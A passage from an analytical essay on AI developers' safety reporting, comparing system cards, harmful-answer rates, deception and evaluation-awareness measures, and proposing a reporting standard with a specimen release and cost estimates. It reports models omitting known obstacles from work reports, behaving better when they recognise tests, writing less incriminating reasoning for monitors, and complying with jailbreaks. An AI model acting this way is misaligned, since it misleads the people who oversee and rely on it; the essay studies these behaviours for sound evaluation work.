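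Both developers get only "partly" for earlier values. OpenAI retests some older models for each new card, which makes the comparison within that card fairer. But it warns that these values may come from later versions of the old models, and that readers generally shouldn't compare them with scores in earlier cards. It has also dropped two prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. It handled a change better on 22 September, when it updated some of its alignment tests but kept the original results in the main text and added an appendix with Astra's results on the new versions. A statistician could use that overlap to link the old series to the new one.

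Embedded assessors, but not the public, now have access to some internal records at both companies, which explains the "partly" on the eighth test.

All four publications fail the last test because their publishers didn't list the figures beforehand, so readers can't tell whether an embarrassing one was left out. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports come closer to following a release calendar, but they don't commit the company to a fixed set of figures either.

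### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's list of model cards is convenient, but it gives only one date for each card. Every dated entry is labelled "Updated", so readers can't tell whether the company first published the Argon card on 13 October or changed an existing one. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that the company may add test results as it revises a model. Without a change log, someone who cites a figure from a card may find a different one there later.

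Readers also have to follow references between documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on known limitations and acceptable use. According to the company's *Frontier Safety* page, full results on severe risks are in separate safety reports, with summaries in the cards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda to the GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna cards and a separate card for GPT-6 Cyber, so the Astra card alone no longer covers the whole family.

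Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 report has one appendix on settings and scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools) and another on sample sizes and confidence intervals, details that readers usually have to hunt for. The contents page suggests that the first appendix is less than a page long, in a report of more than 110 pages, so it may not have enough detail for someone to rerun the tests. Still, readers who want to know whether a difference could be due to chance can look in the second appendix.

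In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI usefully states that its results come from the final deployed checkpoint (the saved version of the model that customers use) unless it says otherwise. The company has been worse at publishing cards on time. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that it launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July without a model card, and xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for that model is dated 14 July. The gap was only five days, but journalists and early customers do much of their reading just after a launch.

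xAI has also changed how it arranges the cards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, goes straight from the introduction to malicious use and loss of control. The July card opens with a series of coding tests.

### What evaluators add

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why the exact version tested matters. SecureBio received access on 26 October and tested variants of one checkpoint with different safeguards. When it switched off the filters that OpenAI runs around the model, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening (presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders). SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

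SecureBio gives both the first and final scores, with their dates, and links to a technical report on its methods and limitations. Reporting only the first score would have made the product look far more dangerous than it was, while reporting only the final one would have shown a perfect result. That perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had already learned that the model failed this test. Testing the model on a new set of similar requests would show whether the fix works more widely.

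The AI Security Institute's part in the Astra card is harder to judge. According to the card's contents list, OpenAI gives the institute's alignment findings about two pages, its monitoring findings roughly one, and Apollo Research's findings less than one. OpenAI labels these sections clearly, so the card gets a "yes" for who ran the test. But a developer that publishes someone else's findings decides how much space they get, and readers need a separate report from the evaluator to see what it would have emphasised. The institute's own *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes trends across more than 30 models instead of scoring each named model.

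CAISI has the advantage of running the same tests on competing companies' models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones and published the results by name. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to outcompete foreign ones, so its conclusions warrant a little more caution than its scores.

Epoch AI gives the best public access to records. For many of the AI benchmarks it runs, it posts the logs, so a reader can open a single question and see the model's answer and how it was scored. These are mostly capability tests, whose transcripts are harmless to publish. Epoch's mathematics test, FrontierMath, also shows why "who ran the test" should include who paid for it. OpenAI commissioned the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support only in December 2024, when OpenAI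 announced a record score on it.

### Harmful answers

Almost every developer reports some version of a harmful-answer rate, so this should be the easiest figure to compare. The table converts published results to the share of harmful answers where possible.

| Source | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Harmful answers to single harmful requests through the API | 5.33% |
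| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Unsafe responses in difficult conversations about violent illicit behaviour | 4.1% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | The same for non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.3% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | Estimated share of outputs in ordinary use that break the harassment policy | 0.0466% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Change in text-safety violations since Gemini 2.5 Pro | −10.4% |

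The highest rate is more than 100 times the lowest, but this is almost no evidence of which model is safer. Anthropic tests only harmful requests and uses a deliberately strict grader. OpenAI builds its difficult set around cases that its existing models handled badly. Google reports a change without a starting level, so readers can tell that the model improved but not how often it fails.

The GPT-5.4 figure comes closest to an official statistic, because it refers to a real population. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card uses conversations people had with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, to estimate that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs will not violate the harassment policy. That means about 466 violations per million outputs, before OpenAI's other safeguards. The four decimal places are hard to justify, because a standard error of 0.0001 percentage points would require about 470 million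 outputs under simple random sampling. People may also use the new model differently from the old one.

Even so, the public can learn more from a figure of this kind than from a score on difficult prompts, and the safe-completion section of the Astra card contains no comparable figure.

Comparisons should be safest within one table from one developer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* gives several models' results on the same categories:

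| Unsafe responses | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 9.9% | 8.7% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 6.6% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The table lists two rates for GPT-5.5 Instant, 8.7% and 3.3%, so anyone who quotes a figure for that model also needs to give the month. Sample sizes matter too, because it would take about 4,500 independent prompts per model to distinguish the difference between 3.3% and 4.1% from chance.

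The way OpenAI chose the prompts favours newer models. Suppose two models are equally safe and each fails on 5% of harmful requests, but mostly different ones. If a tester builds a set entirely from the first model's failures, the first model will fail on all of it and the second on only about 5%. OpenAI's set is surely less extreme, and some of the improvement is probably real. The company recognises the effect in its jailbreak tests, where it expects older models to do badly because the attacks were designed to beat them. Testing the models on requests chosen without looking at an earlier model's answers would show how much of the improvement is real.

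Published rates can't be compared between developers, and often can't be compared between successive cards from the same developer. The closest to a fair comparison is between two models in the same table, neither of which was used to choose the prompts.

An outside tester can make a better comparison by giving several models the same test. CAISI gave models the same overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A gap that large is hard to explain by grading or chance. Some of it could come from differences in how CAISI accessed the models, because it ran DeepSeek's downloadable weights itself, while American companies may apply extra filters to models that customers reach through an API.

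### Deception about work

Measures of misaligned behaviour vary even more, including measures of deception, which every developer considers important. In the summary of its newest card, OpenAI reports that both GPT-6.2 models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). This is worth measuring because a user who asks an agent to fix software needs to know if a step failed.

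The other developers measure different things. Meta's report has sections on whether the model's actions match its beliefs and whether it acknowledges earlier misbehaviour. Anthropic's recent cards have relied heavily on an automated audit, in which one model tests another in many scenarios and a grader scores the transcripts for deception and other traits. An average of those scores is a different measure from the share of tasks in which the model deceived someone. OpenAI's tests have also changed. The GPT-5.4 card included a test of whether the model used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, while the Astra card includes tests for deception about coding and about a broken search tool.

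There is a shared public test, MASK (2025), but it covers a different kind of deception. It asks a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say something else, and counts an answer that contradicts the belief as a lie. xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for Grok 4.1 in its thinking mode. If xAI used all 1,000 public questions both times, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance. But a model that evades every question never lies by this definition. The results also may not carry over to coding, since a model that lies about facts under pressure may still report honestly on its code.

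The only usable comparisons are therefore between models from one developer on an unchanged test, and evaluation awareness weakens those as well. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of noticing that it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores then mean OpenAI is losing ground. A simple model shows when this would be true. If a model misbehaves in a share d of real situations, recognises a share a of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one, then

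measured rate = (1 − a) × d

If the measured rate stays at 2% while the share of tests the model recognises rises from 50% to 75%, the real rate must have doubled, from 4% to 8%. This assumes that the model behaves perfectly whenever it notices a test, which is too strong, since it can notice a test and still misbehave. Signs of awareness in the model's reasoning are also only a rough guide to how many tests it recognises. Mowshowitz is probably right about the direction of the effect, but OpenAI's published results don't show how large it is.

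OpenAI's measure of "verbalized metagaming" has a related weakness. It counts cases where a model writes in its reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. On 9 September OpenAI revised the Astra card to emphasise that the measure covers only what the model writes down. The card also reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. A fall in the measure could therefore mean that a model thinks less about its graders or that it writes less about them. Google's accidental penalty on Gemini's reasoning showed that the second can happen.

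### What the marks leave out

METR's time horizons get nine "yes" marks, but the count doesn't measure how much more informative METR is than Anthropic. METR has spent years on one measure, while a system card covers hundreds of results that staff have to finish before a launch. Unlike METR, a developer also has to decide whether its product is safe enough to release. SecureBio's most valuable contribution was finding a weakness while OpenAI could still fix it, which none of the ten tests measures.

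Length is also a poor guide. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* calls that model's card "a light read" because it lacks much of what Anthropic includes. Anthropic's extra material is often useful, such as its separate results for long conversations about self-harm, but a longer card makes important results easier to overlook. OpenAI moved its assessment of dangerous capabilities from section 10 in the Astra card to near the front in the GPT-6.2 card, which may help readers more than adding 50 pages would.

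A publication could also pass all ten tests when the evaluation it reports is poor. A developer could announce a trial of 20 easy harmful requests, publish every transcript and setting, and report no failures. The documentation would be complete, but the true failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 14%, and the trial would not measure failures on difficult ones. A trial of 3,000 well-chosen requests would be far more useful, even if it were only partly documented.

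The marks also do not cover the step from a result to a decision. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay that compares cards from four developers, argues that a reader should be able to follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the remaining catastrophic risks of using Muse Spark in Meta AI are "acceptable". That is a judgement about how much risk people should tolerate, and no sample size or change log can establish it. The report makes this decision easier to follow by separating the tests that govern it from the broader results on content safety and behaviour.

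### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published by Wan, Klyman and colleagues in December 2025, measures more broadly how much companies disclose about their models. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each, about how they build a model, what the model can do and how people use it. Companies can submit information themselves, and the researchers gather evidence for those that don't.

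| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 58 | 41 |
| Average of the nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |

The index covers topics that the ten tests don't, such as training data sources, energy use and data labelers' working conditions, but it gives little weight to whether a safety figure has a proper denominator. IBM's score of 95 is a real achievement in openness, but IBM's safety figures aren't necessarily easier to compare with other companies' than Anthropic's are. The scores also predate California's law and every 2026 card, so they can't show whether the law has made developers more open.

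The index's average score fell from 58 to 41, mostly because the companies in it changed. Five fairly open organisations, averaging 63, left after 2024, and four newcomers, averaging about 22, joined in 2025. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only 6 points. Even that fall is uncertain evidence of declining transparency, because the researchers rewrote many indicators and made some stricter.

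The average drop of 6 points also combines very different changes. IBM gained 31 points, while the other eight companies lost about 11 on average, and Meta lost 29. Old documents, unlike retired AI models, are easy to test again, so scoring a few companies' 2024 documents against the 2025 indicators could show how much of the drop reflects less disclosure.

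## What should a reporting standard require, and what would it cost?

Several organisations have proposed standards for what AI developers should report, but the proposals differ in what they cover, whom they bind and who can read the results.

### Three existing standards

The most detailed standard is STREAM, which covers reports on tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's ability, the scores, the human or other baseline, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum for a criterion and one point for meeting the criterion fully. For test length, the minimum is to state how many questions the model answered.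 A developer that used only part of a longer test must also give the original length and explain how it chose the questions.

STREAM counts only information in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear in someone else's paper. The developer can leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and prints that party's statement about them. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a report on a poor test can still get full marks.

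STREAM is voluntary. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predate the standard, so the results show ordinary practice, not adoption. At least one report partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but the best-documented test in Anthropic's report met only 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. No report gave an example question or described a result that would have proved its conclusions wrong. Reed and both co-authors helped write STREAM, though they invited the companies to dispute their assessments.

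One example from the comparison shows why such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to pick all the correct answers. o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling, and a reader who saw only the 59% scores would have missed the improvement. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the result.

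Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) cover a whole company instead of one test. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups. Its July draft recommends that companies describe how they govern AI, how AI affects their strategy, how they manage its risks, and which metrics and targets they use. The draft adds no requirements of its own, but helps companies apply existing rules on financial and sustainability reporting to AI. It was still open for comments in late September, according to Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope advises it.)

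Under the draft, companies include only material information, meaning information whose omission could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. This is sensible for an annual report but works less well for safety metrics, because the company decides each year what is material. The BLS publishes the unemployment rate even in months when it barely changes, so readers can see when it moves. If a company left out a low harmful-answer rate as immaterial, readers would have no earlier figure to compare against when the rate rose.

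The EU's version is the only one of the three backed by law. The European Commission's (2025) code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a company to write a Model Report before it puts one of the most advanced models on the market. The company must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, and give all the test results relevant to those risks. It generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

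The company must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but too few to check a failure rate. If a model fails 1.8% of the time, five samples will contain no failures 91% of the time. Officials would need about 165 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. They can request more samples, and the company must also supply any runs that materially affect its assessment.

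Companies don't have to sign the code, and can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. Several leading developers have therefore agreed to write Model Reports, but only officials see them in full, so outsiders can't tell how well companies complete them.

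### Tiers of commitment

A single set of rules would either overwhelm small companies or require little of the largest, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had a similar problem with countries. Mexico's financial crisis of 1994–95 surprised many investors, partly because figures on the country's reserves came out late. The IMF responded with standards for publishing economic data, which now have three tiers.

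| IMF tier | What a country does | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced General Data Dissemination System | Publishes basic figures on one web page and works towards the next tier | A developer lists its safety figures on one page, with the gaps and a plan for filling them |
| Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS) | Publishes set figures at set intervals, with a release calendar and descriptions of methods | A developer publishes a short common list of figures for each model, with a calendar and a change log |
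| SDDS Plus | Adds nine kinds of data, mostly financial | A developer of the most capable models adds outside checks, access to records and retests of older models |

Countries choose whether to join the IMF's data standards, but those in the upper two tiers must follow the rules, and the IMF reports publicly on whether they do. Research by IMF staff in the mid-2000s found that emerging economies in the SDDS paid less to borrow, although lenders may have trusted those countries even if they hadn't joined. For AI developers, corporate customers and insurers could provide a similar incentive. Partnership on AI lists both among the main readers of system cards.

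A country can join a tier and still publish misleading figures. Argentina was in the SDDS throughout the years when its official statistics greatly understated inflation. The IMF's standards mainly cover how countries publish data, so an AI version would still need someone to check the numbers.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, already has tiers of a different kind. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* classifies information by sensitivity as public, shared among trusted networks, or private. For example, a study's limitations are public, but a full description of the threat goes only to trusted networks. The two systems could work together, with a developer's IMF-style tier determining what it must report and the Forum's tiers determining who can see each item.

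### A label for unfinished figures

Many safety metrics aren't ready for a fixed list, because testers are still changing them. Statistical agencies often publish figures at this stage under a label. British agencies used to call them "experimental statistics", and since 2023 have called them "official statistics in development". Producers use the label to let users know that they are still testing the method and want comments.

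The label can also apply to an established figure. In early 2024 the ONS applied it to estimates from the Labour Force Survey, including the UK's main unemployment rate, because too few people were answering the survey. METR's warning about time horizons above 16 hours has much the same purpose.

An AI developer that uses the "in development" label should explain what is unsettled about the metric and set a date by which it will remove the label, renew it or drop the metric. Without a date, developers could use the label as an excuse indefinitely. The label should also be part of the metric's name, since journalists rarely copy footnotes. Developers could probably remove the label fairly soon from a harmful-answer rate on a defined set of requests. They should keep it on deception rates until testers can measure how much evaluation awareness affects those rates.

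### A specimen release

Here is a release for an invented metric, the "unauthorised-action rate (in development)", from an invented developer, Example Labs. This is version 2 of the release, dated 26 January 2027, and it covers the company's new model, Example 4.

| Type of task | Share of customers' agent runs | Test runs | Runs with an unauthorised action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code | 70% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
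| Managing servers | 20% | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| Filling in web forms | 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Headline | 100% | 3,000 | 90 | 1.8% |

| Line | Content | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 1.8%, little changed from 2.4% for Example 3 on the same tasks | Any developer now |
| Breakdown | Rates and weights for three types of task | Any developer now, but confirming the weights needs a secure facility |
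| Interval | 1.3% to 2.3%, with 95% confidence, covering chance only | Any developer now |
| Definition | A run counts if the model opens, changes or sends anything that its instructions put off limits, or tries to | Any developer now |
| Settings | Model version of 5 January, normal safeguards, high reasoning effort, one run per task, two-hour limit, grader version 2.1 | Any developer now |
| Grading errors | Reviewers read all 150 flagged runs and confirmed 90. They found no missed cases in a weighted sample of 300 others | Outside checker |
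| Revision | Version 1, on 12 January, gave 1.6%. A grading fault had hidden five cases | Any developer now |
| Plan | Example Labs registered the test on 1 December and made no unreported runs | Outside checker with the server logs |
| Access | 60 random transcripts online, and all 3,000 for approved researchers | Secure facility for the full set |
| Omissions | No runs over two hours and no internal models. Example Labs withholds the names of customers' tools as confidential | Any developer now |
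| Label | Nobody has measured how often the model recognises this test. Review by July 2027 | Any developer now |

Dividing 90 by 3,000 gives 3%, not 1.8%. The test has as many web-form tasks as coding tasks, but customers mostly use the model for code, and the headline weights the rates accordingly. The interval comes from the weighted standard error,

SE = √(Σ w_k² p_k(1 − p_k) / n_k)

where n_k is the number of runs of each type. This gives about 0.25 percentage points. If Example 3 had the same number of runs and a standard error of 0.3 points, the difference between the models would be about 1.5 standard errors. Example Labs therefore calls the rate "little changed", as the BLS would.

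The interval leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, which is missed cases. By the rule of three, finding none in 300 unflagged runs still allows a miss rate of up to about 1%, which could add a full percentage point to the headline rate. Reading another 300 unflagged transcripts and finding none would halve that limit, and would cost much less than halving the width of the interval.

Developers could supply most of these lines now from their testing logs. Readers would have little reason to believe a developer's own account of the grading errors and the registered plan. A signed statement from an outside checker, as in STREAM, would give them a reason without making the transcripts public.

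### What would the specimen cost?

METR describes in detail how it runs its time-horizon evaluations but does not say what they cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2025) reports that 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 per run. This is only a rough guide, because long tasks cost far more and prices have changed since 2025. The estimate below also assumes $100 an hour for staff and $200 an hour for an outside checker.

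| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running Example 4 and Example 3 | 6,000 runs | $11,000 |
| Reading transcripts from both models | 900, at 15 minutes each | $22,500 |
| Writing the release | 20 hours | $2,000 |
| Outside checker | 80 hours | $16,000 |
| Total for each release | | $51,500 |
| Checking the 3,000 tasks before their first use | 15 minutes each | $75,000 |

Almost 80% of the cost of a release is people's time. METR's experience is similar. Its roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people review the runs in which a model may have cheated.

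Greater precision is expensive. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving an interval takes four times as many runs, and even that works only if the extra runs are on new tasks. With k tasks and m runs of each, the squared standard error of the average success rate is

SE² = (B + W / m) / k

B is the variance in success rates between tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. GPT-5 always solved a third of two-hour tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded in half its runs of each mixed task, B is 1/6 and W is 1/12. Running each task six times, as METR does, would then narrow the interval by only 15% compared with running each task once, and unlimited runs would narrow it by only 18%. To halve the interval, METR would need about 900 tasks instead of 228.

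Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval. After METR expanded its suite in January 2026, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR still lacked measured human times for 26 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Having three people do each of those 26 tasks would take at least 624 hours and cost at least $62,400 at $100 an hour, and more if some attempts failed.

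### Counting the burden

US agencies must estimate how much work their questions cause. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or firms must estimate the hours involved, invite comments and get approval from the White House budget office. The approval lasts at most three years. (Questions to most of an industry normally count even if it has fewer than ten firms, so frontier AI wouldn't escape on that ground.) The basic calculation is

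burden = respondents × forms per year × hours per form

If 15 developers each filed four forms a year, and each form took 20 hours, the industry would spend 1,200 hours, or $120,000, a year. That is very little money for such companies, though it excludes the cost of the tests behind the forms. Fifteen is the top of the range of developers that the chairs of the EU code's safety chapter expected it to cover, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

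Agencies also try to limit the burden on small firms. After a business with fewer than ten employees has taken its turn in a survey, the ONS generally doesn't survey it again for at least three years. This reduces accuracy only slightly, because small businesses make up a small part of most economic totals.

Exempting AI developers by size is riskier, because a small team can release a dangerous model. The EU code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in a Model Report but still requires them to write one. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which is Canadian government guidance, recommends matching disclosure to a system's potential impact and risk. A standard should probably do the same, and use the model's capability to decide which tier applies. A company that only adapts someone else's model could cite the original developer's figures and test what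 it changed.

### Would a standard do more harm than good?

A standard could keep a poor metric in use. Once companies have built software to report a number, and customers have written it into contracts, few people will want to replace it, even if every model scores 99%. The best remedy is to standardise the lines of the release more than the metric itself, since METR's time horizon would fit the specimen's format as easily as an unauthorised-action rate. Metrics on the common list could also have an expiry date. The chairs of the EU code recommended reviewing its safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is too long for a metric when developers may replace a model within months, so one year seems better. Some things must still stay fixed, because nobody can measure a trend if everything changes at once.

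A standard could also favour large developers. An expense of $51,500 per release would be trivial for OpenAI but noticeable for a five-person company. Large companies also help to shape the rules, and STREAM drew on consultation with some of them. Tiers based on capability answer most of this objection, because a company that can afford to train one of the most capable models can afford to report on it. Shared test sets would help too, since checking the tasks is the largest single cost in the example. It seems right that a small company with a very capable model would still have to pay.

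The objection about form-filling is harder to answer. Industry critics of a draft of the EU code warned that six-monthly reports would take engineers away from safety work to write redundant documents. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, a developer has to describe the experience of the people who wrote the test questions, not just how it developed the test. Reuel and colleagues let evaluators leave fields blank, which reduces the temptation to pad. Neither approach detects false entries.

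A short form with random checks would probably work better than a long, unchecked one. The outside checker could trace ten randomly chosen lines from a year's releases back to the logs, which would usually be enough to expose a common fault.
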